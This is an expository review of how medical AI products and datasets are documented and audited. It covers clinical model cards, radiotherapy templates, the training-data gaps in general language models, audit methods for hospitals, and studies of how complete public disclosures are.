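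In testing on 220 scans from five American sites, the product had a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83%. The card does not give the number of scans with bleeding, but only 104 fits both percentages. The product must have flagged 100 of those 104 scans and cleared 110 of the other 116, so it missed four bleeds and raised six false alarms.

The card reports no statistically significant difference in performance by age, gender or location, but the model missed only four bleeds in the test, so the test could have detected only a very large difference in sensitivity between groups. Under "known biases", the developer wrote "None", although the race of the test patients was unavailable.

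Nearly half of the test scans showed bleeding, so 100 of the 106 alarms (94%) were correct. If only 5% of a hospital's scans showed bleeding, about half of the alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist deciding how much attention to give an alarm needs the percentage of correct alarms for their own hospital.

CHAI now publishes completed cards in a public registry. In slides from January 2026, CHAI describes vendors as sharing as much as possible "without compromising IP", which lets them withhold the details Aidoc withheld. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* calls a listing a "stamp of approval" for filling in the card correctly and notes that it doesn't validate the model, but a hurried buyer could assume that it does.

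The format can save work. In CHAI's *Case Study* (2026), an employee of Nabla, which sells clinical AI software, says much of the information for the company's card already existed but "just wasn't formal". Staff from 15 health systems found the card a useful starting point but also wanted information on monitoring, incident response and data stewardship. The study is CHAI's account of its own product, and it doesn't report how accurate the published cards are.

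### AID-RT for radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, AI models outline tumours and organs on scans, plan radiation doses, and convert one type of image into another. The right answer is often a matter of judgement. Two specialists, for example, may draw different outlines around the same tumour. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, argue that general documentation templates leave out details that matter here, such as the patient's position and the scanner settings.

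The group of 16 experts from 13 institutions began work after a European workshop in October 2023. They started from existing templates and hospitals' internal documents, and settled the wording in five rounds of review and voting. Only one of the initial members represented a vendor. The group kept other companies out until the fourth round so that clinicians and researchers could first decide what they wanted to ask.

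The vendors then asked for changes to protect proprietary information. The original group made contact details and some fields about the model's architecture optional, but kept other fields compulsory. These include the main scan settings in the training data and the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

The finished card has 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. One compulsory field covers the reference standard and its quality control, such as which guidelines the specialists followed when they drew the outlines and how the developers handled differences between the specialists. In the evaluation section, developers give the same details about the test data as about the training data. Each clinic can add its own results in another copy of that section.

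A completed card can exceed ten pages. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite research in which non-experts found long documents harder to interpret and less trustworthy, and offer a digital form that shows only the fields relevant to a task. A doctor using the software probably needs something closer to Duke's single page, though a medical physicist installing it may need the full card.

The table compares what the three clinical templates ask.

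| Subject | Model Facts (2025) | Applied Model Card | AID-RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | Location and period | General details; no prompt for dates | Sources and period |
| Patients included | Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Inclusion and exclusion criteria |
| Patient groups in training data | No field for their distribution | Distribution of nine characteristics | Age, sex, cancer stage and others |
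| Meaning of the label | Outcome definition | Type of outcome and output | Reference standard (compulsory) |
| Quality of the labels | No field | No field | Quality control, including differences between specialists |
| Results at the local hospital | Separate rows for local patients | One of several test types | A separate section for each evaluation |
| Base model | No dedicated field | Name and version | Its model card and how the developers adapted it |

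### Tools built on general language models

Many tools that draft clinical notes or answer medical questions use a general language model from another company. This base model was trained on a very large collection of text. The company selling the clinical tool may train it further on medical records (fine-tuning) or only write instructions for it.

A company that builds a clinical tool on another supplier's base model can describe the records it added and the tests it ran. If the supplier keeps the base model's training data secret, the company cannot say which patients or medical sources the data represent. It also cannot rule out leakage. If it tests the tool on published cases, those cases and their answers may have been in the base model's training data.

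OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. Stanford CRFM's report *OpenAI*, part of the research centre's regular assessment of AI developers, gives the company a score of zero for disclosure of data sources.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had made several criteria stricter and added others, and some of the 13 companies were new to the index.

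Google only partly discloses the training data for MedGemma, its family of medical models. Its *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the models as variants of Gemma 3, a general model, and lists kinds of medical images used in training. InfoQ (2025) names MIMIC-CXR among the public training datasets, so a hospital can see that a test on those X-rays might not be independent. For the general data, however, *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) refers to the "original data mixtures" of Gemma 3 and an older image model. The reader has to look for those details in another document, even though Google made both the base model and the medical version.

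Training a model specifically for medicine could narrow the gap. mHealthSpot's *Abridge launches a patient-centered AI platform* reports that Abridge, which makes software that writes clinical notes, is developing a model with the chip maker NVIDIA, using de-identified clinical data. But they are building on NVIDIA's existing Nemotron models, so full documentation would have to cover the data used to train those models as well as the clinical records.

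The clinical templates mostly record the gap in information about a base model's training data without closing it. A developer can answer the Applied Model Card's question about base models with a name and version number. AID-RT also has entries for the base model's own card and the method of adapting it, but that card helps only if it describes the data. Barragán-Montero and colleagues say that how well their template suits general models remains an open question, and suggest that some details, such as scan settings, may matter less for models that can handle many kinds of image.

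Seven members of an American Psychiatric Association committee developed a label for mental health tools with more direct questions about training data. In *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) want developers to name the datasets behind the model and any patient groups or conditions missing from them. They acknowledge that developers may not know enough to report performance and risks, and expect much of the information to come from testing that existing frameworks recommend or require. Testing can show that a chatbot responds badly to people with schizophrenia, but not whether its training data left them out. Their completed example is for an imaginary app, so it doesn't show whether a real company could fill in these fields.

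A company that fine-tunes a supplier's base model without knowing its training data can still write a useful entry. It can name the exact version, link to the base model's card, state that the general training data are unknown, and describe its own fine-tuning data in full. It can also test the tool on private records written after the base model's training ended, which the model cannot have seen. If the supplier replaces the base model, the company needs to repeat the tests and issue a new card.

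### Linking the card to the data's history

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and recommended other checks, such as outside audits. A card is easier to check if it links to a record of data provenance, meaning where the data came from and what people or programs did to them at each step.

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, has a draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, that includes an example of how a health record system could link to Aidoc's model card. The link would help a clinician find the card but would not connect the card's claims to the underlying data.

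Imanov and colleagues propose a much closer connection between documents for medical language models. Their set consists of a datasheet for clinical text, a model card and a provenance record. The record has an entry for each stage: extracting the notes, removing identifying details, standardising the text, labelling, splitting the data, training, evaluation and release. The entry for removing identifying details, for example, gives the version of the method and the share of notes checked by hand.

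The card refers to a checksum for every dataset version, program and model file, so a reviewer could trace a test result to the exact data and labelling rules behind it. A hospital could also use the checksums to confirm that it received the model the developers tested. When the clinical notes are confidential, the developers would publish the checksums and summary statistics and keep the detailed logs for authorized auditors.

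Imanov and colleagues want a program to check the documents before release. One of its measures is completeness:

C = (number of compulsory fields completed) / (number of compulsory fields)

They recommend releasing a model only when C is 1. A field counts as complete if it contains any text and a version stamp, so "Known biases: None" would count as much as a careful answer. They also propose measures that are harder to satisfy with uninformative text, such as agreement between annotators and the share of test notes that closely resemble a training note.

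Imanov and colleagues' worked example on synthetic notes shows that the three documents can fit together, but it is not evidence about the small language model that the card describes. The card excerpt comes with a score of 0.984 for finding identifying details in the notes, slightly above the scores of three alternatives, but the paper describes these scores as "placeholders" that real test results should replace. It also mentions two existing models as possible base models without saying which, if either, was used.

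The leakage figures contain an inconsistency. One table gives the percentage of training notes that resemble a note in the validation or test data, and another gives the percentage of test notes above the same similarity thresholds. The four percentages are identical in both tables, from 6.2% down to 0.2%, although there are 348,600 training notes and only 74,700 test notes. A checksum would not catch this because it can only show that a table hasn't been altered since its release, so someone has to read the table to notice that it may be wrong.

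Imanov and colleagues expect that provenance records will be easiest to keep when developers plan for them from the start, and that adding them to older systems may be costly. They leave it to future research to measure that cost and to find out whether the linked documents improve reviewers' decisions.

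## How reviewers use the documents in an audit

An audit is a structured check of a model against stated requirements. Auditors use datasheets and model cards mainly to decide what to test, and two papers set out methods for doing this. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) is for companies that check their own AI before release. Most of the team worked at Google, and it included Gebru and Mitchell, who had led the work on datasheets and model cards. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to health care, where the auditor may be a hospital that can't change the model.

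Both methods have the same five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or material the audit needs. Liu and colleagues look for failure modes, the conditions under which a model tends to fail in the same way. Their main example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Before the audit, it had outperformed five radiologists on 400 X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.994 against their 0.969.

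### Scope and document request

Auditors begin by writing down what the model is for and what it should achieve. The developer defines the intended use, which covers the condition, the patients and the staff who will act on the output. The hospital is better placed to define the intended impact, which for the hip fracture model included faster admission and surgery, and fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors also list any outcomes so serious that they must never happen. The model card's section on intended use is a good starting point, and auditors can test any differences between that use and the hospital's plans.

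Raji and colleagues call for model cards and datasheets at the third stage of an audit, artifact collection. Auditors tick them off on a checklist before testing starts. If a document is missing, internal auditors can sometimes order the product team to write it, or they can write it themselves with the team's help. Hospital auditors have no authority to order a vendor to write one.

Liu and colleagues also request the documents at this stage. The developer supplies datasheets for the training and test data, and the hospital writes one for the data it will run the model on. An auditor can then compare the scanners, patients and methods of diagnosis in the developer's and hospital's datasheets line by line. The auditor also needs basic facts about the model's design and version, which a model card can provide. If the product has several components, such as one that finds the hip and another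 that looks for a fracture, each component needs its own documents.

The request also covers earlier test results and a data flow diagram. The diagram traces the data from the scanner to the model and includes any images that the software rejects. A datasheet might omit these rejections, but a hospital with many blurred X-rays would want to know about them.

### Ranking the risks

Both methods borrow failure modes and effects analysis from engineering. Auditors list the ways each step could fail, work out the consequences and rank the risks. In the hip fracture audit, they scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death. A frequency of 1 meant at most once in six months, and 4 meant several times a day. Many audits also score how easily staff would notice a failure, but this one left that score out because most failures would have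 been hard to notice, so it would have done little to distinguish the risks.

The combined score is meant to show which risks to test first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it.

They place this ranking before the document request because auditors need some idea of the risks to know what to ask for. But they point out that the composition of the training data can suggest likely failures, such as poor results for a group with few patients, so auditors have to return to the ranking once the datasheets arrive.

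Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary company that wants a smile detector for photo booths. The datasheet shows that the training data is fairly balanced by gender, with 58% women, but that 78% of the people are 45 or younger. In tests, the model performs worse for some underrepresented groups, and the company considers retraining it on more varied data before release. Because the audit is hypothetical, it isn't evidence that the method works.

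### From an answer to a test

Suppose a hospital with two makes of X-ray scanner is considering a pneumonia detector. According to the datasheet, all the training X-rays came from one manufacturer's scanners. This is a concern because X-rays can contain enough information to identify the scanner model. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on 17,587 X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 details of the hospital process. The networks identified the scanner model from the image with an AUROC of 1.00. The hospital would need to test whether the pneumonia detector relies on this information.

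The datasheet's answer leads the auditor to check whether the model misses more pneumonia on X-rays from the unfamiliar make of machine. The auditor collects recent X-rays from both makes. Radiologists label them by the same rule without seeing the model's output, and the auditor runs the model on them at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

Say the sample includes 100 patients with pneumonia for each scanner make, and the model detects 88 of them on the familiar scanners and 74 on the others. The difference in sensitivity is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 25. The auditor also needs patients without pneumonia to compare false alarms.

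A single sensitivity figure for the whole hospital could hide the problem. If 90% of the hospital's pneumonia patients are X-rayed on the familiar make of scanner, overall sensitivity would be 86.6%, barely below the 88% on those scanners. Separate results for each make don't prove that the scanner causes the difference. The unfamiliar machines might be portable ones that staff use for patients too ill to stand, so the auditor should compare similar patients before asking the vendor for a fix.

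Answers about labels can also lead to tests. Many images labelled as collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14 showed a chest drain, so the auditor of a model trained on such labels can test images with and without drains separately. Liu and colleagues reproduce such a result for one model, which had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. These tests often require extra labelling because few datasets record the feature being tested.

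Reviewers can't use the documents to anticipate a failure that depends on something nobody recorded. In the hip fracture audit, the auditor looked through the model's errors and noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled all such cases and found that the model's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The model's AUROC was still 0.980 on X-rays from an American hospital, but its operating point had shifted substantially, so the original threshold could no longer be relied on to give the same balance of missed fractures and false alarms.

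Auditors who examine many small groups will find some poor results by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as hypotheses to confirm in a larger sample. They also recommend adversarial testing, where the auditor alters inputs or seeks out difficult cases, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays.

### What auditors can settle at each level of access

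Some auditors have only the documents. Others can also run cases through the model or examine the data behind it. The table shows how each kind of access helps auditors answer questions about the data's composition and labels.

| Question | Documents only | Documents and queries to the model | Documents and the developer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer split the data by patient? | The stated method, and whether the counts fit it | Not settled, though poor results on new patients are a warning | Settled, if the records have reliable patient identifiers |
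| Which scanners and hospitals are in the data? | The developer's list | Not settled, but auditors can measure performance on local scanners | Cases for each scanner and hospital, if recorded |
| Are there enough patients from each group? | The reported counts | Not settled, but auditors can measure performance in local groups | Actual counts and missing values for each group |
| Does the label match the hospital's purpose? | Usually settled, if the definition is clear and true | How well the output matches the hospital's own reference standard | Whether the labels follow the stated definition |
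| How many labels are wrong? | The developer's own checks | Not settled | An estimate from re-reading a sample |
| Who never got into the data? | A comparison with independent population figures | Performance on such patients, if the hospital treats them | Not settled by the data alone |

A reviewer can sometimes reject a model from its documents alone. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients can turn down a model if the documents show it was trained to predict medical spending. An auditor can also reject a document whose numbers don't add up, but can't confirm from the document alone that a plausible answer is true.

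Query access is the most useful addition for a hospital, because the hospital can use it to test the model on data from its own patients. Liu and colleagues call this a black box audit and want developers to offer it through a web portal or a software connection. They argue that it provides most of the benefit of a white box audit, in which the auditor also has the model's code and parameters, and that developers rarely allow more than queries.

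Liu and colleagues also consider access to the complete training data a low priority. A neural network can make almost no errors on its training data and still fail on new patients, so its training errors are a poor predictor of its performance in use. The datasets are also large and commercially valuable. A datasheet doesn't reveal patient records or images, so Liu and colleagues think developers should be able to share it without difficulty.

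That argument is strong for predicting how the model will perform locally, but weaker for checking the developer's evidence. To rule out leakage, an auditor needs the patient identifiers from both the training and test sets. If the model disagrees with local radiologists, the auditor can't tell from queries alone whether the training labels were wrong or the model learned poorly from correct ones. To find out, the auditor would have to re-read a sample of the training images, as Oakden-Rayner, who also carried out the hip fracture audit, did with ChestX-ray14.

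Local data also have gaps, because hospitals often don't establish the true diagnosis for every patient once a model is in use. Liu and colleagues suggest using adverse event reports and staff feedback as weaker labels, with their limits clearly stated. These sources are likely to miss errors that nobody noticed.

Reviewers need to check the claims in a developer's document even when the developer is honest. The developer wants to sell the product, may not know the full history of the data, and may have changed the model since writing the document. Some developers also make false statements. The California Department of Justice cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims about its products to hospitals and other providers.

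Internal auditors can see more than outsiders, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the company they audit. They warn that an internal audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation, and regard it as only one part of a wider system of checks.

### Report and follow-up

At the end of the audit, the auditors compare the results with the model's intended use and impact and decide what to do. The developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use, although a substantial change may need a regulator's approval. A hospital can require staff to check more of the outputs, stop using the model for certain patients, or withdraw it.

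In the pneumonia example, the hospital might send X-rays from the unfamiliar scanners straight to a radiologist. For the hip fracture model, the proposed remedy was to exclude patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues note that if a model improves care, the excluded patients receive worse care, and they may belong to a group that is already badly served.

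The audit report contains the documents, the ranked risks, the test results and the decisions. Liu and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share these findings. They also want errors reported to regulators even when staff caught them in time, because another hospital may lack the same safeguards. Raji and colleagues recommend a design history file, an idea from medical device regulation. It collects all the development documents so that someone can later reconstruct why the team made each decision.

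Hospitals can also agree in advance to stop using the model immediately if its performance falls below a set minimum. Liu and colleagues expect repeated audits, and for each one the auditor should collect records of changes to the model since the previous audit. A datasheet for an earlier version of the model may no longer describe the training data. The hospital's own datasheet can also go out of date, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner.

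It remains unclear who should do this work, which requires clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools don't teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI regularly, but Liu and colleagues report concerns that few clinicians have the training.

### How often hospitals check

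The best figures on practice come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the chief information officer usually answers it. Among the nonfederal general hospitals that these studies cover, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to represent all such hospitals.

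In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

Government researchers found similar rates in the same survey and an increase the next year. The table compares *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) with *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). The percentages are of hospitals that used predictive models.

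| Local evaluation | 2023, Chang and colleagues | 2024, Chang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all models, for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Most or all models, for bias | 44% | 57% | 53% |
| Most or all models, after deployment | Not asked | 58% | 53% |
| At least a few models, for accuracy | 80% | 82% | Not reported |
| At least a few models, for bias | 73% | 74% | Not reported |

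The two analyses of the 2024 survey probably differ because Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals whose models weren't built into their health record systems. Judging from the table, Nong's 44% seems to refer to hospitals that tested most or all of their models for bias. If so, headlines that fewer than half of hospitals test for bias understated how many do, because another 29% tested some or a few of their models.

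These are hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at a vendor's dashboard. The reports also don't show whether anyone used a datasheet or model card. Chang and colleagues found that 15% of hospitals in 2024 didn't know whether they had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had evaluated them for bias. Those answers suggest that in some hospitals the person who knows most about the technology has not seen an audit report.

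Hospitals often divide responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. In 2024, 66% of hospitals using it said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one group. This could mean that the checking is thorough or that each group expects another to do it.

Everson and colleagues found that 47% of model users did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their models, while 33% did none for most. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally than those using their record system vendor's models. Hospitals with higher profit margins and members of larger networks also tested more. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test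 AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that cost, a lack of technical staff or the belief that testing isn't required may deter others.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 85% used tools from companies other than their record vendor. Such tools are harder to audit because the suppliers of the underlying models disclose little about their training data and researchers are still working out how to evaluate the output.

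The California inquiry may help explain a hospital's answers. The attorney general began it in August 2022 and described the results in a February 2026 comment letter opposing the repeal of a federal documentation requirement. Hospitals relied on vendors' assurances and said that companies withheld important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. Leaving race out had not prevented bias in the cost-prediction algorithm.

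The letter comes from an advocate and describes these findings as applying to "many" or "some" hospitals, without giving numbers. It is good evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. It is also consistent with the surveys, since a hospital may test one or two important models and take the vendor's word for the rest.

### Checklists and contract terms

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, *JMIR AI*, November 2026) provides three tools for the executives who make these decisions: a checklist for auditing a product's effects on different racial groups before purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race or ancestry as an input.

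Runquist describes the proposals as a way to apply existing frameworks and doesn't claim to have shown that the tools change what hospitals buy. The evidence behind them mostly concerns bias against Black patients, and Runquist identifies gaps for other groups.

The medical audit gives a fair idea of what a hospital's contract needs to secure: datasheets for the training and test data, a way to run the model on the hospital's own cases, notice of every update with the reasons for it, and permission to share audit findings with other users. With only the documents, the hospital could not check most of what they contain.

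The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) shows how a buyer might record the answers. A "reporter" writes a short explanation for each criterion and links to the evidence. A "reviewer" then decides whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the criterion is met. The reviewer can be an executive at the same organisation, though the coalition prefers an outside review as well. A hospital can use the checklist during a purchase by requiring the developer to supply the evidence.

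In the coalition's example, the reporter writes that outcomes were similar for all groups except Black patients, who had more emergency admissions at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. Without the reviewer's column, the reporter's answer might have passed as complete.

The criteria are yes-or-no questions, which Raji and colleagues advise against. Requiring evidence makes empty answers less likely, but reading the evidence is a lot of work for a small hospital, which also has little bargaining power with a large vendor. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospital systems and those that mainly serve poorer patients.

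## How often the documents exist and how complete they are

Very few health datasets come with a completed datasheet or a similar document. Heinke and colleagues searched for real uses of the five common templates and found 260 documents covering 254 datasets from all fields. Only 18 of the documents described health data: 11 datasheets, four Dataset Nutrition Labels, two Healthsheets and one Data Card.

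### The search for completed documents

Heinke and colleagues read the papers and websites that introduced the templates, then looked at journal articles that had cited those papers by March 2024. In September 2024 they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the wording of particular questions. They also kept examples they found by chance. Altogether they gathered 3,077 items, used a program to discard articles that hardly mentioned a template by name, and screened the remaining 919 by hand.

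Citations of the datasheet paper were a poor measure of how often datasheets are used. Of the 1,888 publications that cited it, 1,332 could be analysed, and only 64 of those (fewer than 5%) contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

The count of 18 is probably too low. The team included only English journal articles available through its university library, but much machine-learning research appears in conference proceedings. It could not see companies' internal documents, and it left out the dataset cards on Hugging Face because it considers them quick summaries. The searches are also two years old. But even a large undercount would not change the conclusion. If the team had missed nine out of every ten documents, there would still be fewer than 200 for health data. Around the time of the searches, according to Chicco and colleagues, Kaggle held around 330,000 datasets on all subjects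 and Hugging Face around 150,000.

The work required is one likely reason, since the team's own Healthsheet took more than 15 people over two months. Heinke and colleagues also know of no career or funding reward for such work.

Lack of awareness is a weaker explanation, at least among specialists. The team surveyed 29 people who make or use health datasets, of whom 86% had heard of at least one template and 62% had prepared or used one. Users rated the templates "useful" or "very useful" in 37 of 45 ratings. Of the makers' 24 ratings of difficulty, ten were neutral and six were "difficult". The team recruited partly at research conferences, so the respondents probably knew more about documentation than most.

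### Epic's prediction models

Documents about models are more common than documents about datasets, so researchers have mostly studied how complete the model documents are. An early example is a Stanford study by Jonathan Lu and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. They compared the documents for 12 of Epic's commercial prediction models with 220 separate recommendations from 15 sets of reporting guidelines.

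Epic's model documents met barely 40% of the 220 recommendations across the guidelines, according to Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021). The documents for a typical model met about half of the recommendations in any one guideline. This share is probably higher because Epic mostly followed the most popular recommendations, which recur in many guidelines. Those recommendations covered the model's purpose, its training data and the statistics used to measure its accuracy.

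The documentation for Epic's models often lacked details that a hospital would need to judge whether a model suited its patients. Much of it included little about the demographic make-up of the training data, and most of it did not cover tests for bias by race, ethnicity or sex. Only a third of the models had been tested in a setting different from the one where Epic trained them.

A score of 40% is low, but the test was unusually demanding because no single guideline asks for all 220 items. The study also predates the second version of Epic's sepsis model and offers little evidence of what the company gives its customers now.

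### Public summaries of FDA-reviewed devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,430 entries by the end of 2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. For most of them, the public can read a summary of the evidence behind the FDA's decision. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023.

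They recorded whether each summary contained particular facts about the study design, results, safety and bias. Sample size was missing from 53.3% of the summaries, the number of test sites from 81.6% and the demographic characteristics of the patients from 95.5%. Only 24.0% gave the device's sensitivity and 22.0% its specificity. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160.

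Some of these gaps reflect what the regulator requires. Nearly 97% of the devices went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That pathway does not require new clinical evidence for every device, so a summary may omit a test's sample size because the test was never done.

In 2021 the FDA published recommendations on transparency and bias monitoring. Lin and colleagues compared devices from before that year with later ones.

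| Evidence found for each device | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 to July 2023 (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of demographic bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Test data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed article | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Bias assessments became much more common, but four-fifths of the later summaries still had none. The comparison cannot show that the recommendations caused the increase, because the types of device and the manufacturers also changed. Safety results became much rarer over the same period, so the summaries did not become more complete in every respect. Peer-reviewed articles may have declined only because researchers had had less time to publish on the newer devices.

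More recent figures also suggest slow improvement. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries, and fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. The two research teams may have counted differently, so the difference between 4.5% and 15.5% is only a rough measure of progress.

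Researchers who read the summaries by hand can't update their counts as fast as the list grows. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a language model, to read 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50% between 1995 and 2025. The share that described a prospective study, one that collects new data for the purpose, stayed at around 10%.

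On 130 summaries that another team had already read by hand, the language model correctly identified 90% of those with multi-site testing and 85% of those without. If those rates held throughout, the true shares would be about 7% and 47%, not 20% and 50%. The share would still have increased, but this may reflect better testing or only better reporting.

All these researchers worked from public summaries, which contain only part of what manufacturers send to the FDA. Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that a fact missing from the summary may have been in the confidential submission, and the agency's reviewers may have considered it. The figures therefore measure what an outsider can find out, and a hospital committee is in the same position unless the vendor agrees to provide the missing information.

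### Certified products in Europe

European buyers have even less information. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. These were all the available class IIb (medium-to-high risk) products listed in an independent online catalogue in January 2023.

For each product, the researchers collected public information. They spent up to ten minutes on the vendor's website, looked the product up in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, and read open-access articles with a co-author from the company. One researcher then used this material to answer 55 questions about the product's purpose, development, ethics, testing and limits. Each question scored one point if the information was fully available, half a point if it was partly available and zero if it was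 missing.

The 14 products scored between 3.5 (6.4%) and 33.5 (60.9%) of the 55 possible points, with a median of 29.1%. At least some public information was available on the inputs and outputs of every product, but for seven of them the vendors had published nothing about the training data.

The products with a research article scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and those without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Most of the available information evidently came from articles rather than from documents written for buyers. This is a weakness because an article may describe an older version of the software, and Fehr and colleagues could not tell which version the information referred to.

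A longer search might have raised some scores, though the researchers doubt that many readers would spend hours looking. The score also weights every question equally, so a vendor gains as much by naming a data-protection certificate as by explaining how it made its labels.

Only four of the 14 products were in EUDAMED, and their entries had nothing on design, development or testing. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* describes the register as still unfilled and lacking validation details, and cites the FDA's public database as an example of greater transparency.

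Radiology may be one of the better-documented fields. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* identified 26 products on the European and British markets that analyse images of stained tissue. Fewer than half had a peer-reviewed article on their clinical validation, and 24 of the 26 had entered the market under older rules that required no outside review.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

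The largest body of model cards that anyone has studied is on Hugging Face, where most models are not clinical. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined a snapshot of 74,970 models from October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

A program searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
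|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Liang and colleagues found that 32.7% of completed training sections described the training data, while 39.5% covered technical settings such as the number of passes through the data. Combined with the figures in the table, this means that only about 24% of all cards described the training data in the training section. The same calculation gives about 6% for the data used in testing. Some developers may have described their data under other headings, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

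Even the completed sections did not all come from people. About 85% of the environmental impact sections matched text that model-building software inserts automatically.

Later samples look more complete but are not directly comparable. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 cards covered evaluation metrics, model architecture and computing requirements. The cards often mentioned limitations, bias and safety, but rarely in any depth. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, misuse or risks in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. Popular models already had more complete cards than others in 2022, so neither sample shows that the average card has improved.

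Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) sought out high-quality documents for *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, choosing ten model cards and ten datasheets, including the datasheet for the CheXpert X-rays. They still found repetition and uneven levels of detail.

### The emptiest fields

Documents for clinical products are especially likely to lack facts about the data. The table compares the two studies that counted individual facts. The European figures are mostly about training data and include partial answers, while the American figures are about the studies described in FDA summaries.

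| Information | European radiology products (Fehr and colleagues) | FDA summaries (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 5 of 14 (cases in each class) | 46.7% (sample size) |
| Where the data came from | 5 of 14 | 18.4% (number of sites) |
| When somebody collected the data | 3 of 14 | 44.1% (retrospective or prospective only) |
| Patient characteristics | 3 of 14 | 4.5% |
| Scanner or other instrument | 2 of 14 (manufacturer only) | Not counted |
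| How people made the labels | 3 of 14 | Not counted |
| Results by patient group | 5 of 14 | 8.7% |

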